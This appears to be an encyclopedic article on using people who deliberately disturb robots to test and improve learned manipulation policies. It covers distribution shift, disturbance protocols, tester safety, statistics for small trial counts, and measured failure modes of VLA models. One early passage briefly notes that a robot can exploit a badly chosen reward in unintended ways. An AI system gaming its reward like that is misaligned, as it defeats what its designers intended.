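# Human adversaries in robotic object manipulation: using people to find failures and improve learned policies

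## Learned manipulation and the person who tries to defeat it

Robot manipulation is the part of robotics that deals with grasping, moving and using objects. For decades engineers wrote the rules for these tasks by hand. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the field from those rules through deep learning to imitation and reinforcement learning, and most recently to systems that build on large language and vision models. The newer systems learn tasks such as picking up a cup from data. They tend to work well in situations that resemble the data, but their behavior elsewhere is much harder to predict.

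A human adversary is a person who deliberately makes a robot's task harder, for example by pulling an object out of its grip or moving one it is reaching for. The purpose is to test the robot or to produce training data that will make it more robust.

### How a robot comes by its policy

A policy is the function that turns what the robot senses, together with any instruction, into its next movement. Roboticists write it as π(x) = u, where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings (in practice camera images, joint angles and sometimes force readings) and u is a command to the arm and gripper. The function is usually a neural network. Some policies make one decision per attempt, using a view of the table to choose the point and angle of the grasp. Others issue a new command many times a second until the task is over.

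Self-supervised trial and error takes the least human labor of any way to get a policy. The robot tries grasps at random, a sensor records whether each one worked, and a network learns to predict success from the picture. *Supervision via Competition* (Pinto, Davidson and Gupta, 2016) describes a version in which the network takes a small patch of the image and estimates the chance of success at each of 18 gripper angles, ten degrees apart. The policy then uses the patch and angle with the highest score. No person labels anything, but the robot needs many attempts. An earlier model of this type used more than 50,000 grasps, and researchers at Google ran between 6 and 14 arms in parallel to collect 800,000.

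Reinforcement learning extends trial and error to tasks with many steps. The robot receives a number, the reward, at each step, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total:

J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Someone also has to decide what earns a reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a robot can exploit a badly chosen reward in ways its designers did not want, and that exploration on real hardware can be costly or unsafe.

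Imitation learning does not use a reward. A person steers the robot by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. The simplest method, behavior cloning, then trains the network to give high probability to the person's action in each recorded situation. In the survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that demonstrations capture things that are hard to specify any other way, such as how firmly to hold a wet cup.

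Vision-language-action (VLA) models are large-scale learned policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Two well-known ones are π0 and its successor π0.5. According to Gao and colleagues, π0 is trained first on varied data from many robots and then on curated recordings of the target task, from about 5 hours to over 100. π0.5 is also trained on material from the web, among other things, which helps it handle objects absent from the robot data.

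### Why such policies break

Suppose an operator records fifty demonstrations of putting a mug on a shelf. In every one, the gripper comes down over the handle, closes and lifts. The trained policy brings the gripper down a centimeter too far to the left, and one jaw clips the mug and turns it so the handle points away. None of the fifty recordings shows a mug at that angle with a gripper already low beside it. The network still outputs a movement, as it does for any input. The gripper will probably close and lift, since that came next in every recording, and the robot will carry an empty gripper to the shelf.

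This is called distribution shift (textbooks often say covariate shift), meaning that the states a policy meets in use differ from those in its training data. Here the policy's own errors cause the shift, which leads to more errors. If a policy makes a mistake at one step in a thousand while it stays in familiar states, and every step after the first mistake is also wrong, it will take about 19 wrong steps on average over a task of 200 steps and about 71 over 400. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If the policy could recover immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes this as the contrast between errors that grow quadratically with time and errors that grow linearly. The quadratic case is the worst case, and many real mistakes do no harm, but it explains why a policy can match its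 demonstrations almost perfectly and still fail at the task.

More demonstrations help only if they cover the situations the policy handles badly. A skilled operator rarely knocks the mug, so another fifty clean recordings add very little about how to handle a knocked mug. Gao and colleagues likewise argue that fine-tuning VLA models on successful episodes alone may not teach them to recover.

Self-supervised grasping has a different weakness in its sensor. In the setup Pinto and colleagues describe, a force sensor in the gripper registers a success if the object is between the fingers. USC Viterbi, the engineering school of the University of Southern California, gives the example of a bottle, which a robot can hold weakly by the top or firmly around the middle. Both grips lift the bottle, so both go into the training data as successes. Unless the weak grip happens to slip during the lift,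 nothing in training favors the firm one. Collecting more grasps with the same sensor would repeat the error.

Both weaknesses can go unnoticed in an ordinary test. If the tester puts the mug where the operator used to put it, and counts a lifted bottle as a success, the policy may look excellent.

### What a person can disturb

A disturbance is a single act against the task. A person can change the forces on a held object, the positions of objects, the instruction, or which object is used and what shape it has.

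*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested policies trained by reinforcement learning against several physical disturbances. Experimenters forced the gripper open after it had grasped a part, which tests whether the policy tries again after losing it. They moved the target while the robot was inserting a memory stick, and they bent and shifted a flexible timing belt during assembly. The policies coped in the cases the paper illustrates.

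The timing of a person's interference matters as much as which object they move. Moving the target before the robot starts only changes the starting position, but moving it halfway through the reach makes the robot's current plan obsolete. A policy that commits to a long sequence of movements from one camera image will then continue toward the old spot.

An adversary can challenge the robot without interfering during the run by handing it something heavy, slippery or lopsided. Gao and colleagues observe that recognizing a new cup is not enough to determine how to grip it, so a robot can identify the object correctly and still drop it.

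Changing the instruction only makes sense for policies that take one, mainly VLA models. *Leap-VLA* (2026) shows episodes from LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that alters familiar tasks. When the instruction was reworded but the task stayed the same, the robot behaved as before and succeeded. When the instruction described a changed task, the policy's characteristic failure was to go back to the task it had trained on. *Leap-VLA* takes the rewording result as a sign that the policy follows the meaning of the instruction. That may be so, but a policy that ignored the instruction and always did the trained task would also pass that test. Only a changed task can distinguish between the two explanations. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026), another benchmark, tests a wider range of language conditions: a paraphrase, an instruction for a different task, random English words, and no instruction.

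Both benchmarks use scripted disturbances, which a program applies by a fixed or random rule without responding to what the robot is doing. Scripts are easy to run and repeat, but they include only the disturbances their designers thought of. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks on these grounds, because they mostly change the scene in predetermined ways and leave out the disorder that follows a real failure, such as an object knocked somewhere unexpected. A person, however, can see how the robot is holding the stick and pull in the one direction that will free it.

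A learned program can play the same opposing role in simulation (a simulated adversary), and so can a second robot arm (a robot adversary). In experiments by Pinto and colleagues, one arm tried to snatch what the other was holding.

### Opponents and helpers

In most research that puts a person in the loop of robot learning, the person helps the policy rather than trying to defeat it. The best-known method is DAgger (dataset aggregation), from 2011, which Gammelli and colleagues describe as a cycle. Researchers train a first policy on demonstrations, let it run the robot, and record the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes. An expert then gives the right action for each state, and the researchers add these answers to the training data, retrain the policy, and repeat. The data now cover the states the policy actually reaches, such as those with a knocked mug, and this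 is how DAgger reduces the growth of error from quadratic to linear. Gao and colleagues caution that this guarantee rests on assumptions and does not promise good performance from a finite amount of data.

Labeling every state is tedious, so later variants of DAgger require less of it. In HG-DAgger, the expert watches and takes over the controls when the policy performs poorly. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot requests help in states that look unfamiliar or risky. A corrective intervention, in which a person takes over to fix a mistake, is the helpful counterpart of a disturbance.

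DART, a method in the same family, comes close to using an adversary. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) explains that DART collects data without running the learned policy. It perturbs the expert's actions during the demonstration, so the expert has to steer back and the recording shows how. The injected noise makes the task harder, but no person directs it.

A helper and an adversary both widen the range of states in the training data, but only the helper's corrective intervention also shows the robot what to do in those states. A disturbance becomes training data when something else indicates the right response, whether that is a reward for holding on to the object or a person who steers the robot out of trouble afterwards. A recording of this steering, which starts in a bad state and ends in success, is a recovery demonstration. *RePO-VLA* (2026) combines the two roles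 on a real robot. People create the bad state by hand, because friction, contact, fluids and soft materials are hard to script, and then teleoperate the robot back to success.

A helper has to wait for the policy to fail, which is slow because a decent policy may fail only once in fifty attempts. An adversary can cause a failure on nearly every attempt, but those failures reflect the adversary's ideas and may look nothing like the ones that would occur without interference.

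### Reasons to want an adversary

The most direct reason to study people who try to defeat a robot is that some people will do so anyway. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) object that most work on human-in-the-loop learning assumes a cooperative supervisor. They cite three studies of people mistreating robots, though the studies do not all show the same thing.

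Two of these studies come from a shopping complex in Osaka. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, Dražen Brščić and colleagues, who presented their study in 2015, sent a remotely operated robot on patrol there. The robot politely asked anyone standing in its way to step aside. Children blocked its path on purpose, mostly in groups with no adult nearby, and some went on to hit and kick it. In response, the team programmed the robot to head for taller people. For the companion study, *Why do children abuse robots?*, Kanda, Nomura and colleagues (2016) interviewed children who had behaved this way. Most said they did it because they were curious about the robot's reactions or enjoyed it, and about half thought the robot could perceive what they were doing.

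The third study, *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008), took place in a laboratory. The researchers told 20 students and employees of a Dutch university to give a robot electric shocks whenever it made a mistake. All 20 went to the maximum of 450 volts while the robot pleaded with them to stop. In a second experiment, the researchers handed students a hammer and told them to kill a small crawling robot. The study provides little evidence of what strangers do unprompted, but it suggests that an experimenter will not have much trouble finding people to act against a robot.

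These studies support the claim that robots in public places will meet people who deliberately obstruct them. None of the robots was manipulating anything, however, so the studies don't show how often somebody will snatch a cup from a robot's gripper.

The other reason, which would hold even if everybody were kind to robots, is that an easy opponent teaches little. Stefanos Nikolaidis, one of Duan's co-authors, compared training against one to playing tennis against someone who always lets you win, in an interview with USC Viterbi. A weak grip and a firm grip on the bottle both count as successes until somebody pulls on it. Then the weak grip fails and the firm one holds, so the robot can learn which is better. But the pull can't be too strong. If the opponent wins every time, for instance by breaking the gripper, both grips fail and the robot again can't learn which is better, which is why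 Nikolaidis added that the robot must "still be allowed to succeed".

Still, few researchers have tried it. Duan and colleagues described their 2019 experiment as the first they knew of in which a robot learned from adversarial users. It ran in simulation, and participants pressed keys to apply a force. *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025) introduced disturbances during the recording of teleoperated demonstrations. These two studies, the hand-made failures in *RePO-VLA*, and occasional robustness tests in which experimenters force a gripper open make up most of the published work in which people deliberately oppose the robot. The literature on scripted disturbances and on corrective intervention is far larger.

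## Running a test in which a person disturbs the robot

The best-known early tests of this kind were informal demonstrations. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Its researchers then put a rubber glove on the hand, tied two of its fingers together, threw a blanket over it and prodded it with a stuffed giraffe, and the hand still completed most of its moves. In 2023 Cheng Chi and colleagues tested Diffusion Policy, their new imitation-learning method, on tasks that included pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. They waved a hand in front of the camera and shifted the block while the robot was lining it up. In another run they shifted the block after the robot had finished and was moving away, and the robot went back to correct it.

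Both groups showed that a learned policy could cope with a good deal of interference. Neither reported a success rate for these tests, so readers can't tell from them how often the robot would cope.

Two more recent protocols are better examples to follow. The first, FRBench-Real, is the physical half of the benchmark that accompanies *RePO-VLA*. A two-armed robot pours water, prepares vegetables, tidies a desk or folds a towel, and a person disturbs the robot once per trial. The second is part of *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for household robots with six settings that involve a disturbance. Most of its trials run in simulation, where a simulated hand moves the objects, and a smaller matched set runs on a physical robot.

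### What to disturb, when and how hard

Testers choose a disturbance based on what they want to know, such as whether the policy will change its plan or try a second grasp. FRBench-Real uses three types: displacing an object, forcing it to slip, and getting in the way of the arms. In *RobotAgentBench*, a hand slides the target along a shelf, moves a bag of coffee beans before the robot can grasp it, or pushes the coffee machine while the robot is pouring beans into it. Other settings change only the light, in one case by switching the shelf light between full and quarter strength every two to three seconds. Since nothing has moved, a policy that fails there but succeeds under steady light probably has a vision problem.

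A visible hand changes the camera image as well as the scene. If no hands appear in the training data, the policy may fail because a hand is in view, regardless of where the target ends up. A tester can check for this with sham trials, in which the hand enters and leaves the camera's view without touching anything.

The tester should time each disturbance by the robot's progress through the task rather than by elapsed time. If the tester pushes the mug eight seconds into every trial, a fast policy may already be holding it while a slow one is still reaching, so the push tests the two policies differently. FRBench-Real therefore ties each disturbance to a phase of the task. A usable rule would be to push the mug when the gripper begins to close.

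The most useful advice on how strongly to disturb the robot comes from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a Toyota Research Institute (TRI) study that had no human adversary. The team compared policies on new objects, cluttered scenes and unfamiliar robot stations. It aimed for tasks on which policies would succeed about half the time, and avoided changes that would make most trials fail. If a disturbance defeats every policy, or none of them, the tester can't rank them. They can find the right strength in a pilot, preferably with a policy that won't be in the comparison.

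It also helps to define the strength of a disturbance in terms a person can reproduce, such as ten centimeters between two strips of tape or a pull of five newtons on a spring scale. FRBench-Real fixes a "nominal magnitude" for each disturbance in advance, though no person will match it exactly every time.

One disturbance per trial is the safest default. If the tester moves the bag and then the machine, and the robot spills the beans, it may be hard to tell which move caused the spill. Mao and colleagues include a setting with both moves in sequence, but they also test each move separately, so a reader can compare the three settings.

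Finally, the task must still be possible after the disturbance. The simplest check is to have an operator complete it by remote control from the disturbed state. If a skilled operator can't, a policy's failure there means very little. *RobotAgentBench* avoids some impossible cases by requiring the hand to move the product to another place on the same shelf level.

Time limits can also make a task impossible. The TRI team found that, contrary to their expectation, policies did better at turning a mug upright on the real robot than in simulation. When they cut the real trials off at the simulator's time limit, the real success rate fell to a similarly low level. A disturbed robot must repeat part of its work, so some slow recoveries will count as failures under a limit that suits undisturbed trials.

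### Keeping the tester safe

To pull an object out of a gripper, a tester has to put a hand near a moving arm while deliberately pushing its policy into unfamiliar states. The relevant standard is ISO 10218, on the safety of industrial robots, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. It is meant for factories and may not bind a university laboratory, but it is the obvious place to start. The revision incorporated guidance on people working alongside robots from a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. It also refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because safety depends on the whole setup, including the tool and the object. An arm that is harmless with an empty gripper is dangerous when it holds a knife, so nobody should disturb a task like the TRI team's apple slicing by hand.

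A common safeguard, speed and separation monitoring, slows or stops the arm as a person comes close. This protects the tester but spoils the test, because the robot halts whenever a hand reaches for the object. A test with physical contact needs power and force limiting, which lets the arm keep moving but restricts how hard it can press on or strike a person. The limits are stricter for a trapped body part than for one that can recoil, so the tester should keep fingers out of the gripper and never let a hand come between the arm and the table. The limits must be enforced by the robot's own safety controller, where the policy cannot override them.

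A tester can avoid much of the remaining risk by keeping a distance from the robot and pushing the object with a stick or pulling it with a string. A second person can hold the emergency stop and have no other job. The published FRBench-Real protocol specifies the type, size and timing of every disturbance but has no rule for protecting the operator, so anyone who uses it should add one.

### Scoring the trials fairly

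The operator in FRBench-Real doesn't know which policy is running. The operator picks one of several network ports, each connected to a different policy, and an author who takes no part in the trials keeps the record of which is which. Blinding is more important here than in an ordinary robot test because the operator also delivers the disturbance. Someone who hopes the new policy will win may unintentionally push a little more gently, or half a second later, when they know it is running. Even with blinding, an operator may come to recognize a policy by how it moves.

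*RePO-VLA* also chose and froze every policy before the disturbed trials began. Training produces many saved versions of a policy, and picking the one that did best in those trials would let luck inflate the results.

Starting conditions need the same care. The TRI team laid a picture of the intended scene over the live camera image, and the operator moved the objects until the two matched. They then ran every policy once from that scene, in random order, before going on to the next. That way, changes in lighting or gripper wear during the day affect all the policies about equally. In a disturbed test, the type and timing of the push should also stay the same within each such group of trials.

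Even careful scorers make mistakes. TRI's evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot grasped the apple. A separate group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials and disagreed with the evaluators about success in 2.3% of cases and about the individual questions in 6.25%. Yes-or-no questions suit disturbed trials because asking whether the robot touched the object again after losing it can distinguish a robot that nearly recovered from one that carried on with an empty gripper.

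The tester should also measure ordinary competence separately from recovery. Suppose two policies each succeed in 3 of 10 disturbed trials. Policy A reaches the moment of the disturbance in nine trials but recovers in only three, so its main weakness is recovery. Policy B also recovers in three trials but reaches that moment in only four, so it mostly fails before the disturbance. In FRBench's simulated half, scoring of recovery starts only after the software confirms that the failure occurred. FRBench-Real uses a simpler method, reporting success on the same tasks with and without a disturbance. This comparison shows whether a policy was weak to begin with, but a tester will learn more by also recording how far each trial got before the push.

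*RobotAgentBench* is less helpful for measuring how much a disturbance lowers performance, because that requires running the same task with and without the disturbance. One of its VLA models, InternVLA-A1.5, scored 44.2 out of 100 for robustness to disturbances and only 11.3 for manipulation, but the two scores cover different sets of tasks. The manipulation score covers 26 tasks, many of them long, while the robustness score covers six variants of a few shorter ones. Both give credit for partial progress.

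The physical trials were still worth running, because on the matched subset the model's robustness score fell from 42.7 in simulation to 30.0 on the real robot. The two other systems' scores differed by less than three points between simulation and the real robot.

### What ten trials can show

FRBench-Real gives each policy ten trials per task and condition, which is normal for the field. Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 methods for robot hands in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* and found that ten was the most common number of real-world trials per condition among papers that stated one.

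A success rate from ten trials is a rough estimate, and a confidence interval shows how rough. For s successes in n trials, with p = s/n, the 95% Wilson interval is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

Unlike the simpler textbook interval, it never runs below 0 or above 100%, and it doesn't shrink to nothing when every trial succeeds.

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
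|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

The first three rows are real results from FRBench-Real. When the task was pouring water under disturbance, π0.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, *RePO-VLA* in 3, and a version trained on four times as much recovery data in 8.

The intervals for 2 and 8 successes overlap slightly, but the difference may still be real, and the TRI team warns against treating overlap as a sign of noise. A direct comparison is better, usually with Fisher's exact test when samples are small. If the two policies were equally good, the ten successes would fall at random among the twenty trials, which can happen in 184,756 ways. The first policy gets eight or more successes in 2,126 of these, and the second does in another 2,126. A split at least this lopsided therefore has a probability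 of 4,252/184,756, or about 0.02, which is decent evidence of a real difference. For 3 successes against 2, the same test gives a probability of 1, which is no evidence of a difference. Even 7 successes in 10 against 2 in 10 would miss the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The threshold should be stricter when there are more than two policies. Three policies make three pairs to compare, so the Bonferroni correction, which the TRI team generally uses, divides 0.05 by three, giving about 0.017. The result of 0.02 would then be slightly too high to count as significant.

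FRBench-Real also reports that π0.5 succeeded at tidying a desk in 2 of 10 trials without a disturbance and in 3 of 10 with one. These samples are too small to conclude that the interference helped.

Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a policy that fails about one time in seven. If a policy fails a fraction f of the time, the chance of seeing no failure in 20 independent trials is (1 − f)²⁰, which drops to 5% only when f reaches about 14%. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% at the same confidence level takes 59 trials without a failure.

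Planning a comparison means working backwards from the difference that the tester wants to detect. A common approximation for the number of trials per policy is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 60% against 80%, n comes to about 80. For 60% against 70% it is about 350, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials. The TRI team ran 50 real trials per task, policy and condition, which is generous by the field's standards. By the same formula, that gives about a 60% chance of telling 60% from 80%. The team itself sees a serious risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

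*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluating robot policies, expresses the uncertainty in a form that is easier to act on: the probability that one policy is better than another. In its example, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gives an 11% chance that the second policy is better. That may be low enough to choose which policy to develop further, but not to announce that the first is superior.

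Matching the trials, so that both policies face the same scene and the same push, can reduce the number needed. Only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. Abuelsamen calculates that telling success rates of 50% and 70% apart takes 93 trials per policy when the trials are unmatched, but 57 matched pairs if the policies disagree in 30% of scenes. The 30% is an assumption, and if they disagree in 50%, the advantage disappears. Delivering the push consistently helps because inconsistent pushes produce disagreements unrelated to the policies.

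Showing that a particular disturbance harms a policy requires undisturbed trials as well as disturbed ones. Abuelsamen proposes about 100 of each for such a claim, or 40 per disturbance if the aim is only to rank several disturbances. He has not run this protocol and acknowledges that it would take a lot of resources. A more modest step is to follow *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), which reports 30 trials per task and gives the raw count and Wilson interval beside every percentage.

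Sequential tests save trials by letting the tester check the evidence as it comes in and stop once it is strong enough. Gao and colleagues cite one that needs up to 32% fewer trials. Graded scores can save more. Abuelsamen reports that Snyder and colleagues used 18 trials with a continuous score to establish a difference that would have needed 80 pass-or-fail trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind and validates it on simulated and real evaluations. The tester must choose the stopping rule beforehand, because running ordinary tests after every trial and stopping at the first good result will produce false discoveries.

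### A fixed schedule or a free opponent

Almost everything that makes these comparisons fair also makes the person less of an adversary. The operator in FRBench-Real follows a schedule that fixes the type, size and timing of the disturbance, and then does nothing more. The operator supplies the physical contact but makes no decisions, and isn't allowed to exploit a weakness in the policy even if they see an obvious one.

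A person who is free to choose how to disturb the robot can exploit a weakness in its policy, and will probably need only a few attempts to find a pull that works. But nobody can repeat the session exactly. Testers improve with practice, so the policy tested last faces a stronger opponent unless the order is random. Testers also get bored, and some may stop opposing the robot. One participant in the user study by Duan and colleagues began to help it.

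Free adversaries also complicate the statistics, because trials with the same person resemble one another. Suppose ten people each disturb the robot ten times. If the correlation between two trials by the same person is 0.1, the average is as uncertain as one from 100/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 53, independent trials. If one very determined tester does all hundred trials, the results may depend more on that tester than on the policy. A free test therefore needs several people. It also needs limits on what they may do, such as three touches per trial and a maximum force, because otherwise a tester can make the robot fail by never letting go of the object.

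It is sensible to use both kinds of test in turn. People first attack the robot freely while the experimenters record which disturbances work. The experimenters then put those disturbances into a fixed schedule and run it blind on every policy. The TRI team did something similar when it informally tried many scene changes on earlier models before choosing which changes to test. Using earlier models was a good choice because a schedule developed against only one of the compared policies will target that policy's weaknesses and make its rivals look better than they are.

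## The kinds of failure that disturbances bring out

When a disturbance makes a robot fail, the policy has usually failed to respond to one fact: that the gripper is empty, which object the instruction named, what to do with it, where it is now, or that the instruction has changed. A robot can get all of these right and still fail because its grip is weak or the object has an awkward shape.

Most of the measured rates come from fine-tuned versions of π0.5, and they may not carry over to other policies.

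### Carrying on with an empty gripper

Sometimes a robot closes its gripper on nothing, or loses the object, and still goes through the rest of the task. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases on a humanoid robot running π0.5. In one, a bottle slipped from the robot's grasp and tipped over, and the robot went on to make the motion of inserting it into a cup carrier. In the other, the robot missed a plate and then performed the handover to its other hand without the plate. The researchers noticed the pattern while reviewing ordinary trials, in which nobody disturbed the robot. They call it a recurring failure but give no rate.

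Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) staged the same failure in *PerturBot* to measure it. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 500 demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a named object into a named container. In 50 trials, a script made the gripper close on nothing. The robot still lifted in 82% of them, only slightly less often than when the gripper held the object (94%).

However, a robot that lifts nothing may still recover and finish the task. In *Imagining Recovery*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) forced a simulated robot's gripper open while it was carrying an object, and the π0.5 policy still finished the task in 65% of episodes. A robot that lifted nothing and then went back for the object would fail the *PerturBot* test but pass this one.

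As in the earlier example of the mug, the policy has probably learned that a lift always comes next. But Chen and colleagues found that another VLA model trained on the same demonstrations, Gemini Robotics On-Device, more often tried the grasp again. Both models planned 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, so plan length doesn't explain the difference either. The researchers suspect that Gemini's broader pretraining does, though the two models also differ in size and architecture.

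### Reaching for a conspicuous object

Many robots have a camera on the wrist. During a demonstration, the operator steers the robot toward the target, so the target comes to fill the camera's picture. A policy trained on such demonstrations can learn to move toward whatever is prominent in the picture, regardless of the instruction.

To test for this, Liu and colleagues placed a real object near the wrist camera, where it did not block the correct grasp. The fine-tuned π0.5 went for this distractor in 68% of 50 trials. When the instruction named the conspicuous object, the robot selected it in 88% of trials. This does not by itself show that the robot was following the instruction, because a policy that always went for the most conspicuous object would also do well on this test.

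Removing the wrist camera cut the share of trials in which the robot chose the distractor to 12%, but the robot selected the named object in only 48% of trials. Its success rate on the ordinary task also fell from 42% to 26%.

### Doing the familiar thing to a familiar object

If every demonstration with a bowl shows the robot picking it up, a policy can predict a grasp from the word "bowl" alone. A disturbance that introduces a new verb, such as "push the bowl", exposes this shortcut.

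The pick-and-place task has only one verb, so Liu and colleagues ran this test in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark. They chose five pairs of tasks that share an object, such as pressing a stapler and moving it, then set up the scene for one task and gave the instruction for the other. In 100 trials, the fine-tuned π0.5 did the task the scene was set up for 52 times, the instructed task 36 times, and neither 12 times. It had trained on both tasks in each pair, so a missing skill does not explain the failures.

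Liu and colleagues call this "noun lock-in", but the experiment can't establish that the noun was the cause. The scene's layout also matched the familiar task, so either cue could have triggered the familiar action.

### Why more of the same data does not help

*PerturBot* explains the empty lift, the distractor and the ignored verb in the same way. In each case the policy has learned a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a cue that happened to predict the right action in training instead of the evidence that ought to decide it. The paper expresses this in terms of information:

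I(d; e | s) = I(d; e) − R

Here d is the decision, e is the evidence it should be based on, and s is the shortcut cue. I(d; e) measures how much information the evidence gives about the right decision, and R is the part of that information the cue also gives. The difference, I(d; e | s), is what the evidence adds for a policy that already uses the cue. If this difference is zero, using the evidence does not help the policy during training.

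It can reach zero in two ways. With the distractor and the verb, the cue and the evidence always agree in the demonstrations, so R is as large as I(d; e). With the empty grasp, the robot always lifts after closing its gripper, so there is no decision to learn and I(d; e) is itself zero. Adding a distractor to the training images can break the agreement between cue and evidence without changing the correct movement. But editing the demonstrations cannot show a policy what else to do after closing its gripper, so somebody has to record that behavior.

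If this account is right, adding successful demonstrations should hardly help, and it hardly did. Doubling them from 500 to 1,000 raised ordinary success from 42% to 48%, but the robot still went for the distractor in 66% of trials and lifted after an empty grasp in 80%.

Liu and colleagues then changed the data in three ways. They used an image generator to add distractors to the wrist camera's pictures, and wrote detailed captions that stated the object, its position and the action. They added 200 recordings of random arm movements and 200 of failures, each cut into short segments and labeled with what the robot actually did. The operators failed on purpose by missing objects, pushing them the wrong way or closing the gripper on nothing. The new segments replaced part of each training batch, so the policies all trained for the same number of steps.

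| Training data for π0.5 | Ordinary success | Went for the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| 500, with edited wrist images | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| 500, with detailed captions | 54% | 62% | 78% |
| 500, with random and failed movements | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| 500, with all three | 84% | 20% | 24% |

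The edited images mainly reduced the distractor failures, and the random and failed movements mainly reduced the empty lifts. This is good evidence for the paper's explanation, since a general benefit from more varied data would have reduced both kinds of failure together. In the verb test, the full method cut the familiar-action failures from 52% to 19%, but leaving out the captions raised them to 43%.

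The drop from 82% to 24% shows that the retrained policy lifts less often after an empty grasp, but not that it tries again. The policy could not have learned to try again from the added recordings, because none of them continues from the failure to a correction.

Ordinary success rates give little warning of these failures. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a score, GroundFscore, that needs no robot trials. They edit 100 recorded observations, sometimes in ways that should leave the robot's movement alone (a distractor off to one side) and sometimes in ways that should change it by a known amount (a different object in the instruction). If P is one minus the size of the unwanted changes, and S is the share of the required change that the policy makes, the score is

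GF = 2PS / (P + S)

A policy that ignores its input has a perfect P but an S of zero, so its overall score is zero. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding failures on the robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary success.

### Reaching for where the target used to be

To test how policies cope when their plans go out of date, Zhang and colleagues moved the target 12 centimeters in simulation before the arm reached it. π0.5 completed the task in 44% of episodes and X-VLA in 6%. X-VLA plans 30 movements at a time and carries them all out before it observes the scene again. These long plans are a plausible cause of its low rate, because the model wasn't weak in general. It had the highest success rate of any unaided model, 61%, when something knocked the arm off course. The rates count completed tasks, so they don't show how many failed attempts went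 to the target's old position.

The team also ran a version on a real robot arm, in which an operator moved every object midway through the episode. The protocol, not the operator, determined when to move them. π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 20 episodes, although it almost never failed when nobody moved the objects.

CoRe, the repair method that Zhang and colleagues propose, leaves the policy unchanged. When it detects trouble, it works out how the policy would have continued from an earlier state, puts the arm and any relevant objects back where that continuation needs them, and returns control to the policy. With CoRe, the robot succeeded in 19 of the 20 rearranged episodes, and it usually had to put back only the object named in the instruction. This suggests that the policy still had the skill but could not apply it from the new arrangement.

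### Missing a change of instruction

When the instruction changes partway through a task, the robot may already be holding the wrong object, a difficulty that doesn't arise when the instruction has a new verb from the start. Zhang and colleagues built a simulated test, LangSwitch, with nine such mid-task changes. Some name a different object, some require a different skill, and some contradict what the robot has already done. A program makes the change after 30%, 55% or 75% of the fastest time the policy normally takes to complete the first task.

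π0.5 succeeded in 98% of episodes with no change and 36% with one. The timing mattered a great deal, as the first row of this table shows. The other rows come from the same paper's physical disturbances, which were timed within the relevant stage of each task.

| Disturbance to π0.5 | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instruction | 60% | 19% | 28% |
| Target moved 12 cm | 51% | 44% | 37% |
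| Target tipped over | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| Held object dropped | 66% | 66% | 63% |
| Arm knocked off course | 35% | 30% | 47% |

When told to pick up a different cube, π0.5 succeeded in 87 of 100 episodes if the instruction came early and in none if it came later. Zhang and colleagues explain that the policy often locks onto the object it is already handling. Their results with CoRe give this some support. When they set CoRe to return the robot to a later point in the interrupted movement, success fell from 91% to 37%, apparently because the robot was still far enough into the old task to continue it.

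They also conclude that timing hardly matters for physical disturbances. The average does stay between 41% and 46%, but timing mattered for some individual disturbances. Moving the target late did more harm than moving it early, and a knock to the arm did the least harm when it came late. Each figure comes from 200 episodes, so differences of 14 and 17 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

On the real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 6 of 20 episodes when the new instruction named a different object and in 1 of 20 when it required a different skill. A tester who changes instructions only near the start of a task will therefore greatly overestimate the policy's performance.

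### What an adapting opponent adds

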